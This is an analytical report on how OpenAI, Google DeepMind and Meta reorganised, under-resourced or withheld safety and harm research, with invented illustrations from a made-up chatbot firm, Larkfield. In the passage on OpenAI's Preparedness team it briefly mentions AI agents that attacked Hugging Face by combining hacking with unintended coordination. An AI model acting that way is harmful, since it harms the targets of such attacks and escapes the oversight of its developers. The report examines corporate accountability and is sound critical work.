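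OpenAI had reasons not to promise that much. In the fourth year of the illustration, the team would get 540 units, more than five times what the whole company had when it made the promise. A team of 25 people might not be able to use that much compute well, and few boards would commit a fifth of all future compute to one problem before seeing results. But a smaller percentage of a growing total would still have given the team more compute than 20% of a fixed amount. Five per cent of each year's compute comes to 200 units over the four years, compared with 20 units under the fixed promise.

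### What the Superalignment team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that leadership routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

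The sources establish that the team asked for more compute than it received, that leadership repeatedly turned it down, and that nobody had settled what OpenAI's promise meant. They do not quite prove that OpenAI broke the promise. After ten months, a team receiving 5 units a year out of 100 would have had about 4, and a team whose compute was mostly due in the fourth year would have had fewer than 2. Kahn gives no figure for what the team got, so "nothing close to 20%" could be true under either schedule. The vagueness hurt the team, which could not point to an amount it was owed by a certain date.

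Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power over the previous few months, and that its research had become harder and harder to do. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company.

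Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work. If those five are right, the team suffered because its advocate lost his influence, and perhaps because some executives resented him. A sixth source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start, which suggests that ordinary competition with other teams caused the shortage. Both accounts could be true, since a team already losing arguments over compute would lose more of them without Sutskever.

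The evidence for a third possibility, that OpenAI wanted to stop an unwelcome finding, is much weaker. None of Kahn's sources mentioned such a finding, and the team studied how to control future systems, so its results were unlikely to threaten a product on sale. Competition for compute, made worse by the loss of Sutskever, is a better explanation. Evidence is missing on whether leadership refused flex requests from every research group at about the same rate, which would mean compute was simply scarce, or refused mainly this team, which would mean someone had decided that its work mattered less.

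Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a reply on X and set out an approach that, in Kahn's summary, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. There is a reasonable scientific case for this, since researchers can check their ideas against models that exist. But it also redirected effort towards the safety work a company needs to launch its next product. The 2023 announcement had described the new team's research as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

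OpenAI's later version of the pledge blurred that distinction. In August 2024, Altman reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This sounds more generous because it refers to the company's computing resources rather than what it had secured by a past date, but "safety measures" can include almost anything that makes a product safer. If the monitoring that adds about 20% to OpenAI's compute costs covered all of the company's work, it would take up about 17% of the total (20 of every 120 units), and OpenAI could nearly meet the 2024 pledge without doing any safety research. OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of how it met either version.

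Another OpenAI group, AGI Readiness, broke up in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Some of its work passed to the new chief economist, and Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. Fortune (2024) named him as one of several people at OpenAI who had faced problems over research they wanted to publish, and recalled that Altman had rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. This makes unwelcome findings a more plausible motive for closing AGI Readiness than for closing Superalignment. Difficulty in publishing may explain why Brundage left, but would not explain why OpenAI did not keep the group together under someone else.

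### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI changed its safety organisation three times in the first eight months of 2026. The first change was the closure of its Mission Alignment team, which it had disbanded by February. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that seven employees moved to other teams, while other reports put the number at six. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. A team with that purpose might never produce a finding that threatened a product, and there is no report that this one did. Its closure is therefore weak evidence of a cut in safety research, although lists of OpenAI's lost safety teams usually include it.

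The July reorganisation affected far more people. It put all the safety teams under one research executive, Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese. OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

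Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave a second reason besides bringing safety into decisions earlier. In a memo that WIRED saw, he wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. Taken at face value, these are reasons to give safety staff more influence. Chen later said that OpenAI had moved compute from training towards safety, which supports that reading and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was starving safety research of resources.

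The reorganisation changed who settles disputes over compute. Safety and research both report to Glaese, so she can settle a conflict between them alone. If they reported to different executives, it would go to someone above both, and other people might hear about it. The change could help safety teams, since Glaese came from alignment research and now has authority over researchers who might otherwise outrank them. It could also hurt them when a model is late, because she is responsible for both the model and the tests that could delay it.

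In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and planned how to prevent them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The spokesperson gave ETV Bharat the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

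Both accounts say that senior staff in different subject areas now handle the work, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian news agency's summary of the Financial Times report, says that Dylan Scandinaro, who led Preparedness, will now concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves, which matches one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement. In early July OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). By mid-August, on either account, Scandinaro covered one area of risk, and the statement named nobody between the area leaders and Jain. It is reasonable both to call this the same team under a new arrangement, as OpenAI does, and to say that the separate team has gone, as the Financial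 Times does.

A separate team is better placed to assess some dangers because they cross the boundaries between subjects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined hacking skill with an unintended ability to coordinate. A cybersecurity specialist might examine the hacking and a self-improvement specialist the coordination, but neither has the job of judging them together. Under OpenAI's arrangement, that job falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

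Critics of the change pointed out that it came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when the team that assesses catastrophic risk might have been expected to gain importance. But the attack was public, so closing the team could not hide it, and there is no report that Preparedness had given executives a warning they wanted to suppress. If the team had written a warning about the agents before the attack, concealment would be a much more plausible motive.

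OpenAI's commercial position explains the pattern better. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that ETV Bharat put at up to $1 trillion, and it was losing ground to Anthropic. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, while Anthropic's had grown from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Brockman was rebuilding the leadership to overtake Anthropic among business customers. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same week in August, and one of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders.

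The upheaval also reached people who had nothing to do with safety, which is some evidence, though not strong, that OpenAI was not singling out safety staff. Safety and ethics still lost a disproportionate number of senior people. Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, all left within about two months. Adnkronos argues that the successive closures of safety teams can hardly be an organisational coincidence, and that is probably right. A company that repeatedly decides it doesn't need separate safety teams has a settled preference, but the preference may come from wanting to release models faster rather than from anything the teams found.

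### Google's responsibility team

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The group tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Some members feared losing their independence and their access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, without which they might not know what to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the Journal's report.

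Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability "to inform safety for our models and products". This addresses fragmentation, which was not the concern the staff had raised. A promise to keep the group's compute and headcount would not have met their concern either, because a researcher can keep the same salary and chips and still not hear that developers have changed how a model is trained.

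Google's earlier reasoning also counts against the move. In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind, and its *Building for our AI future* explained that this would put them closer to where the models are built. In 2026 the company moved its responsibility staff away from there. Circumstances may have changed, and the two groups may not be the same people, but Google has not publicly explained why closeness mattered less in 2026 than in 2024.

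The one precedent for putting such work in global affairs is the Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against Google's published AI principles. In January 2024 it lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, according to four people quoted in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. The team reviewed projects and did not test models, so its history is only a loose guide to what will happen to the 90.

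Competition accounts for most of Google's wider reorganisation. Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI after delays and departures, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). An engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google's usual response to serious underperformance was "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". But neither competition nor underperformance explains why Google moved the responsibility group to global affairs, since it could have let DeepMind concentrate on building models faster by moving the group to another research division.

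Moving Google's AI safety team into global affairs gives executives who deal with governments a say over research that governments may want to see, though no source reports that Google wanted to control a particular finding. A study showing that long conversations with a chatbot harm some users, for example, would help regulators and embarrass the executives who lobby them. Those executives might ask for the study to be published promptly, but they would also have a professional reason to prefer a different one, much as the sugar industry's research director judged a rat experiment by its use to the industry. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) says that the move also raised concerns about the group's ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models, where a delay of a few weeks could matter. Competition for resources explains this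 move less well than it explains the other 2026 changes. The best test of the move's effect will be whether the group's studies appear as often and are as critical as before.

### Who publishes the safety share

Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if companies regularly published how much of their compute goes to safety research. None of the leading developers appears to do so. Anthropic has come closest, with its estimate of about 6% for one week of July 2026. One week is too little to show a trend, and the company chose both the week and the definition of safety work.

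Chen gave the size of the shift at OpenAI, 5% to 10% of compute, but not the share safety had before. If safety had been getting 1%, it might now get as little as 6%. If it had been getting 15%, it might now get 25%.

A company could still lower a figure after publishing it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had outside reviewers, including several prominent critics of the industry, grade nine developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Those pledges were specific enough for critics to notice the changes, whereas after ten months the staff of the Superalignment team could not say how much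 compute OpenAI had promised them.

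## Studies of product harm that companies stopped, reviewed or did not publish

A company can decide which of a research team's findings are published without cutting the team's staff or compute. The fullest evidence of how companies make that decision comes from Meta and concerns social media and virtual-reality headsets. Meta also develops AI, but none of its disputed studies tested a chatbot. The disputes at Google and OpenAI are about AI itself, but fewer internal documents about them have become public.

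### How a study moves through a company

Suppose a researcher at Larkfield, the invented chatbot developer, suspects that the chatbot stops giving cautions about extreme dieting when a teenager keeps talking to it. A manager must first approve the project, and might agree only to a smaller question, such as whether the chatbot gives a caution in the first ten messages, which it nearly always does. The study would be accurate but miss a fault that appears later in the conversation.

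The researcher next needs the conversations. Larkfield's privacy staff have good reasons to restrict access to children's messages and might release only conversations with adults. The researcher could then show that cautions fade over time, but a critic could reply that nobody had shown this for teenagers.

Lawyers and communications staff then read the draft. They look for personal data, trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. They can also ask the researcher to soften the wording, drop the product's name or add a paragraph about planned improvements. Finally, an executive decides whether and when to publish the paper.

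Early refusals leave the least evidence. A manager who turns down a research question may leave only a message or two, whereas an executive who blocks a finished paper leaves a draft that several people have read. The disputes that have become public are therefore mostly about late decisions, and they are a poor guide to how often companies turn studies down at the start.

### Google's review of a paper on language models

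In October 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, sought internal approval for a paper on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. She had written it with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that the models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and wrote so fluently that readers might credit them with understanding. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

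In November a Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She said that otherwise she would agree a leaving date with the company. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

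Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks, but the authors had given them a day and then submitted the paper to a conference without waiting for comments. He said the reviewers found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had only ever checked his own papers for sensitive material, not for the quality of the literature review.

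Dean's objections may have been fair, but they explain a demand for revision better than a demand for withdrawal. Authors can add missing references after a conference accepts a paper. No public document shows that Google acted to protect a product, and its dispute with Gebru was also about her criticism of its record on diversity.

Bender worked for a university and did not need Google's permission, so the paper still appeared in March 2021, with Mitchell listed under a thinly disguised name. By then Google had fired Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

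Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review that year for research on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as the oil industry, China, content recommendation systems, face analysis, and the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light.

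One of those papers was about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people next on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft had warned that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead stated that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, which changed the paper's substance as well as its tone.

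Reuters later reported a milder case, in which lawyers edited a paper showing that language models can reproduce passages of their training text. They changed "dangers" to "risks" and "concerns" to "considerations". Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, protested to colleagues, but the paper kept its central finding. Dean said in the same period that Google was improving its review process because too many checks could become cumbersome. Managers promised a more transparent process in 2021.

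### Google DeepMind's publication limits

In April 2025 the Financial Times, relying on current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had made its approval process for publishing research tougher. Researchers had to persuade more people before publishing, and the company could delay generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. Staff said the purpose was to stop rivals from benefiting.

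Publication counts are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that AI companies and leading universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the developer of a commercial product, Gemini, probably contributed.

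One employee told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than competitors such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and another on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and Google DeepMind said that its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. If the employee is right about both papers, the reviewers wanted to avoid controversy as much as to protect Gemini, but the public lost safety information in both cases. Delaying a paper on how to build a stronger model, by contrast, does little harm to safety research and might even help by slowing the spread of dangerous abilities.

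### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects work. In December 2025 WIRED, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs, and that at least two of the economic research staff had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

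Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a memo to staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world has to take responsibility for the results as well as publish research. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work that helped the public see both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

OpenAI had published uncomfortable estimates before. In 2023 its researchers calculated that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. That paper estimated which jobs the technology could affect, a less awkward subject for a company than how many people have lost their jobs.

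The complaint is about redirection, not withdrawal. Kwon's memo fits that reading, because a preference for solutions gives managers a reason to hold back a paper that only describes a problem. But no draft that OpenAI refused to publish has become public, so the evidence is weaker than in Google's case, where outsiders could read the paper and judge the objections.

### Meta's Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta, then named Facebook, planned an experiment, codenamed Project Mercury, on how its products affected people's lives. Its researchers would randomly ask some users to leave Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with users who stayed. The survey firm Nielsen would help combine questionnaires with activity logs and smartphone data. Random selection was important because unhappy people may use social media more, so comparing heavy and light users can't separate cause from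 effect. Staff thought the design was much better than those of outside studies.

The main source for what happened next is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a filing by lawyers for school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. It quotes documents that Meta had to hand over. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project and never published the result, reasoning that bad publicity about the company had biased what participants reported.

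Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs at Meta, questioned whether the company could attribute the whole effect to publicity, and another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third feared that if the results were bad and Meta withheld them, a leak would make the company look like the tobacco firms. The message was conditional, so it is unclear whether its writer had seen the results.

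Unredacted court papers made the project public in November 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in Legal Reader, replied that the company had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects", the influence of what people already believe. He said the pilot tested whether this design worked, and the study ended because it did not. According to Fast Company, Meta's position is that it was disappointed with the method, not the results.

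The weakness Stone described is real. A drug trial can give half the patients a placebo so that they don't know whether they are being treated, but people who take a break from Facebook know they are doing so. Participants who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better, and say that they do. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking about expectations beforehand, or by measuring something that depends less on opinion, such as sleep. If Mercury's pilot showed that its safeguards had failed, Meta had a scientific reason not to run the larger version unchanged.

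Meta's reason not to publish was weaker because outside researchers had already published a similar finding about leaving Facebook, with the same limitation. In 2025 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues released a far larger experiment from Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for the six weeks before the vote scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. This small effect suggests that Mercury's pilot was unlikely to have revealed a dramatic harm to the average user. The project also shows that Meta could take part in such research and see it published. The academics, not the company, had the final say over the project's papers.

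The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked whether the company could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with more depression or anxiety, and Meta answered "No" to both. The pilot does not fully support this accusation, because the lawyers describe its participants only as people who stopped using Facebook, not as teenage girls. But Meta's staff had written in 2019 that young people openly blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression, and a candid reply would have mentioned this.

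In 2023, after senior executives had resolved what the documents call a "legal escalation", Meta researchers began to follow 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. Early results showed that 37% paid little attention to how they were using Instagram and 28% had trouble controlling their use. Meta has not published these results, according to the districts. One employee objected to the study's catchy acronym because it would sound more interesting in a leak.

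### Children in virtual reality

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the US Senate in September 2025 about research on virtual reality. They were among a group of current and former employees who gave Congress documents supporting the complaint that lawyers had discouraged researchers from gathering data on children. The Washington Post described an April 2023 interview in which a German mother told Meta's researchers that she did not let her sons meet strangers through the headset. Her teenage son interrupted to say that adults had several times sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten.

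Sattizahn and another researcher told the Post that their superior ordered them to delete the recording and all written records of what the boy had said. Meta's report on the German research mentioned that parents and teenagers feared grooming, but it left out the boy's account of an actual approach.

The documents also showed a change of policy in late 2021, six weeks after former employee Frances Haugen leaked Meta's research on teenagers. Lawyers proposed that staff studying sensitive subjects involve a lawyer, so that their messages would count as confidential legal advice. They also suggested writing more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". This advice made results harder for a court to obtain and less clear to readers, though researchers could follow it without cancelling any studies.

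Meta replied that the group had picked a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues connected with its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including work on young people's safety. It also said privacy law in the United States and Europe requires companies to delete data they collected about young children without a parent's consent. That requirement could justify erasing the recording, but it would not have prevented the report from including a sentence about what the boy said without identifying him.

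### What the courts have decided about Meta

No court has ruled on why Meta stopped Project Mercury. The school districts' papers became part of a test case from Breathitt County, Kentucky, one of about 1,200 districts with similar claims. The *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* records that the judge refused to decide that case for the companies without a trial, which means the evidence was strong enough to go to a jury. Meta settled in May 2026, less than a month before the trial date, according to Geo News' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

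In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps (WXXI News, *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, 2026). The state had relied on internal correspondence and on investigators who posed as children. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention (CityNews, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal both decisions. The jury's finding is the strongest official conclusion so far that Meta concealed what it knew, but it concerns what the company told the public, not how it managed a particular study.

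The largest case, brought by a coalition of states, ended after eight days of trial. Meta agreed on 26 August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to limit teenagers' use of its apps, but still denied the allegations, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports that a judge entered the judgment the same day.

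Meta's settlement with the states does little about unpublished research. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a ban on misleading statements about safety features and an independent auditor, who has wide access to information and can raise concerns with the states. No listed term requires Meta to publish its studies, and the company could comply with the ban by saying less about safety.

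### Why a company may prefer not to know

The states built their case largely on Meta's own research. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, they obtained it through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. So a survey that a company commissions to improve its product can become evidence against it years later.

Research is especially risky for a company accused of deception, because denying that its product is addictive may be merely careless if it never looked into the question, but can look like a lie if it has studies that suggest otherwise. Meta argued in the states' case that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis and that the science is too uncertain for its statements to be knowingly false. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*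 (2026), the judge let the claim go to trial and cited a 2019 Instagram presentation on teenagers' well-being that described addiction as common, as well as a report on a Meta study in which most of the clinicians surveyed believed that social media could be addictive.

Early estimates of the possible penalties in the states' case against Meta reached $1.4 trillion, according to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). Meta's lawyer told the court that the states were taking studies out of context and that the company had tried to act on what it learned. Whether or not this was true, a rival that had never surveyed teenagers would have had fewer studies that the states could use against it.

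In many negligence claims, a company is liable for harms it should have known about as well as those it knew about, and the school districts' lawyers accuse Snap, the owner of Snapchat, of "willful blindness". A company's incentive to avoid studying harm therefore depends on how much more a court will make it pay for knowing about the harm than for failing to find out.

This example uses invented figures. Larkfield thinks there is a 25% chance that its chatbot seriously harms teenagers. If it does, Larkfield expects to pay $40 million in court if it never studied the question, or $200 million if it studied the question and ignored the answer. Given the 25% chance, the expected costs are $10 million and $50 million. If a repair costs $8 million, studying the problem and fixing any harm has an expected cost of $2 million, so Larkfield should do the study. But if the only remedy is to end long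 conversations, which would lose $100 million in sales, that expected cost rises to $25 million, and Larkfield would save money by not doing the study. Courts could reverse that calculation by making companies pay more than $100 million for harms they had failed to investigate.

Rules that force companies to disclose their findings can, like lawsuits, discourage safety research. If a company must publish every completed safety study, its managers have a reason to end a study at the pilot stage or never approve it. Rules that require a particular test and publication of the result remove that choice. Strauss and colleagues see secrecy about records of AI products in use as a rational response to lawsuits and competition, since those records can reveal bias or manipulation. They recommend legal protection for companies that share the data with researchers. This would weaken companies' motive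 to avoid learning about harms, but lawmakers would have to draft the protection narrowly so that a company couldn't escape responsibility for a harm by disclosing it.

### Counts of published research

If legal and commercial pressures affect what companies study, their published papers might show it. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to high-risk uses, such as "clinician" or "misinformation". When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

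By this measure, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas. The table gives the count for each main topic and its share of all the generative AI papers from that group.

| Topic of paper | Companies (1,527 papers) | Universities (3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
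| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation only about a third as often. This fits commercial incentives, because customers will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Lawsuits over harm to users would give companies the most reason to avoid persuasion and addictive features, but universities, which have much less to fear from such lawsuits, neglected those subjects just as much.

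The counts are small and the search is crude. It would miss a study of emotional dependence on a chatbot if the abstract contained none of the chosen words. Strauss and colleagues report that no paper in their sample covered addiction or relationships with AI. But in March 2025, at the end of their period, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released joint research that included a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. OpenAI helped publish this finding, though a company might be expected to withhold it.

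In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

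These figures measure influence over which research gets attention. They cover all AI research, not safety in particular, and end around the time ChatGPT was released. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their totals as a minimum because authors do not always name their funders. They also suggest that the fall after 2020 may mean companies were publishing through their own channels instead.

Neither count can reveal suppression, because both omit papers that a company blocked. If researchers at one company propose one paper on persuasion and publish it, while researchers at another propose twenty and managers refuse nineteen, each company's published total is one.

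Researchers also have ordinary reasons to avoid some subjects. Studying persuasion and dependence usually requires experiments on people, which are slow and expensive. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 specialists, most of them at universities, who rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle to such work and lack of money as the second. One researcher had to abandon a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commerce and partly to a conviction that the gravest danger lies in future models that act on their own.

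A balanced set of topics would not prove openness. Google's paper on recommendation systems would be counted under the same subject whether it warned of polarisation or promised fairness. Records of which studies researchers proposed, and what became of each, would be better evidence. Meta's figure of nearly 180 approved studies is part of that record, but it does not include the number that the company refused, stopped or kept private.

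## Contract terms for outside grants: termination, publication and disclosure

Unlike an in-house team, a university group with company funding has a written agreement about the research, and the company can lawfully end the work only as that agreement allows. How much this protects the researchers depends mainly on seven clauses, covering payment, termination, review of drafts, publication, confidentiality, data and disclosure of the sponsor.

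### The wording each side would want

The table shows how lawyers for Larkfield, the invented chatbot developer, might draft each clause of its two-year, $500,000 grant for the dieting study, and what the university might ask for instead. The wording is invented, but several of Larkfield's clauses resemble those in Coca-Cola's real agreements with universities.

| Clause | Larkfield's draft | The university's draft |
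|---|---|---|
| Payment | "Larkfield will pay in eight quarterly instalments while this agreement remains in force." | "Larkfield will pay $250,000 on signature and $250,000 after twelve months. The university may keep and spend both payments if the agreement ends early." |
| Termination | "Larkfield may end this agreement at any time on 15 days' notice." | "Larkfield may end this agreement only for research misconduct, or for failure to deliver the work after a written warning. It must give its reasons in writing." |
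| Prior review | "The university will send every draft to Larkfield for approval." | "Larkfield may comment on a draft within 30 days. The researchers decide which comments to accept." |
| Publication | "The university may publish once Larkfield has accepted the final report." | "The researchers may publish at any time after those 30 days, including after this agreement ends." |
| Confidentiality | "All information about Larkfield's products is confidential." | "Confidential information means code, security details and personal data that Larkfield has marked as confidential. It never includes the researchers' findings." |
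| Data | "When this agreement ends, the university will return or destroy all data and work in progress." | "The university owns its results and may keep a secure copy of the data behind them for five years." |
| Sponsor's name | "The university may name Larkfield as a funder only if Larkfield asks it to." | "Either side may disclose this agreement, its value and its terms from the day of signature." |

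### Payment and termination

Under Larkfield's draft, each instalment is $62,500. If Larkfield's letter arrives in month fifteen, the university will have received five instalments and will lose the remaining $187,500. The university's draft brings the second half of the grant forward to month twelve, two months before the awkward finding. Even then, if the university spends the grant evenly, it will still hold $187,500 at the end of month fifteen, and Larkfield could ask for it back unless the agreement lets the university keep it.

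If the researchers made their discovery in month ten, Larkfield might still refuse to make the second payment. That would break the agreement, but the university would have to sue to enforce it, and may be hoping that Larkfield will fund other departments.

A right to terminate without giving a reason strengthens every other right the sponsor has. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examined several agreements that gave Coca-Cola this right. U.S. Right to Know, a consumer group co-directed by Ruskin that investigates the food industry, had sent 129 freedom-of-information requests to public bodies in five countries. The 87,013 pages of replies included only five research agreements, with universities in Louisiana, South Carolina, Washington state and Toronto. The agreement for a study of diet and body weight in South Carolina let Coca-Cola terminate on 15 days'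 written notice with no explanation.

Steele and colleagues accept that a funder sometimes needs to leave early, for instance when a lead researcher bullies staff or fails to deliver the work. They note that clauses allowing termination without a reason are common in commercial contracts, but object that these go well beyond what such situations require. The university's draft allows termination only for justified reasons. Larkfield could still allege misconduct, and Apotex blamed Nancy Olivieri's breaches of the trial rules only after it had given a different reason for ending the trials. If the sponsor must state its reasons when it terminates, a court or an inquiry can at least compare them with any it offers later.

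For a study of an AI system, the termination clause should also cover access to the model. The university could ask for a sentence such as "Larkfield will keep the tested version available to the researchers until this agreement ends." Larkfield could fairly object if that version turned out to be dangerous or expensive to run, so a workable clause might let it move the researchers to a secure copy but not end their access.

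### Review and publication

A sponsor's right to comment can be useful, because a company's engineers may spot a real mistake. Most of Coca-Cola's agreements let researchers reject its comments. But as Sarah Steele explained in Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘should upload research contracts alongside papers’*, a sponsor that can terminate at will can threaten to end the study and take the data if researchers ignore its comments.

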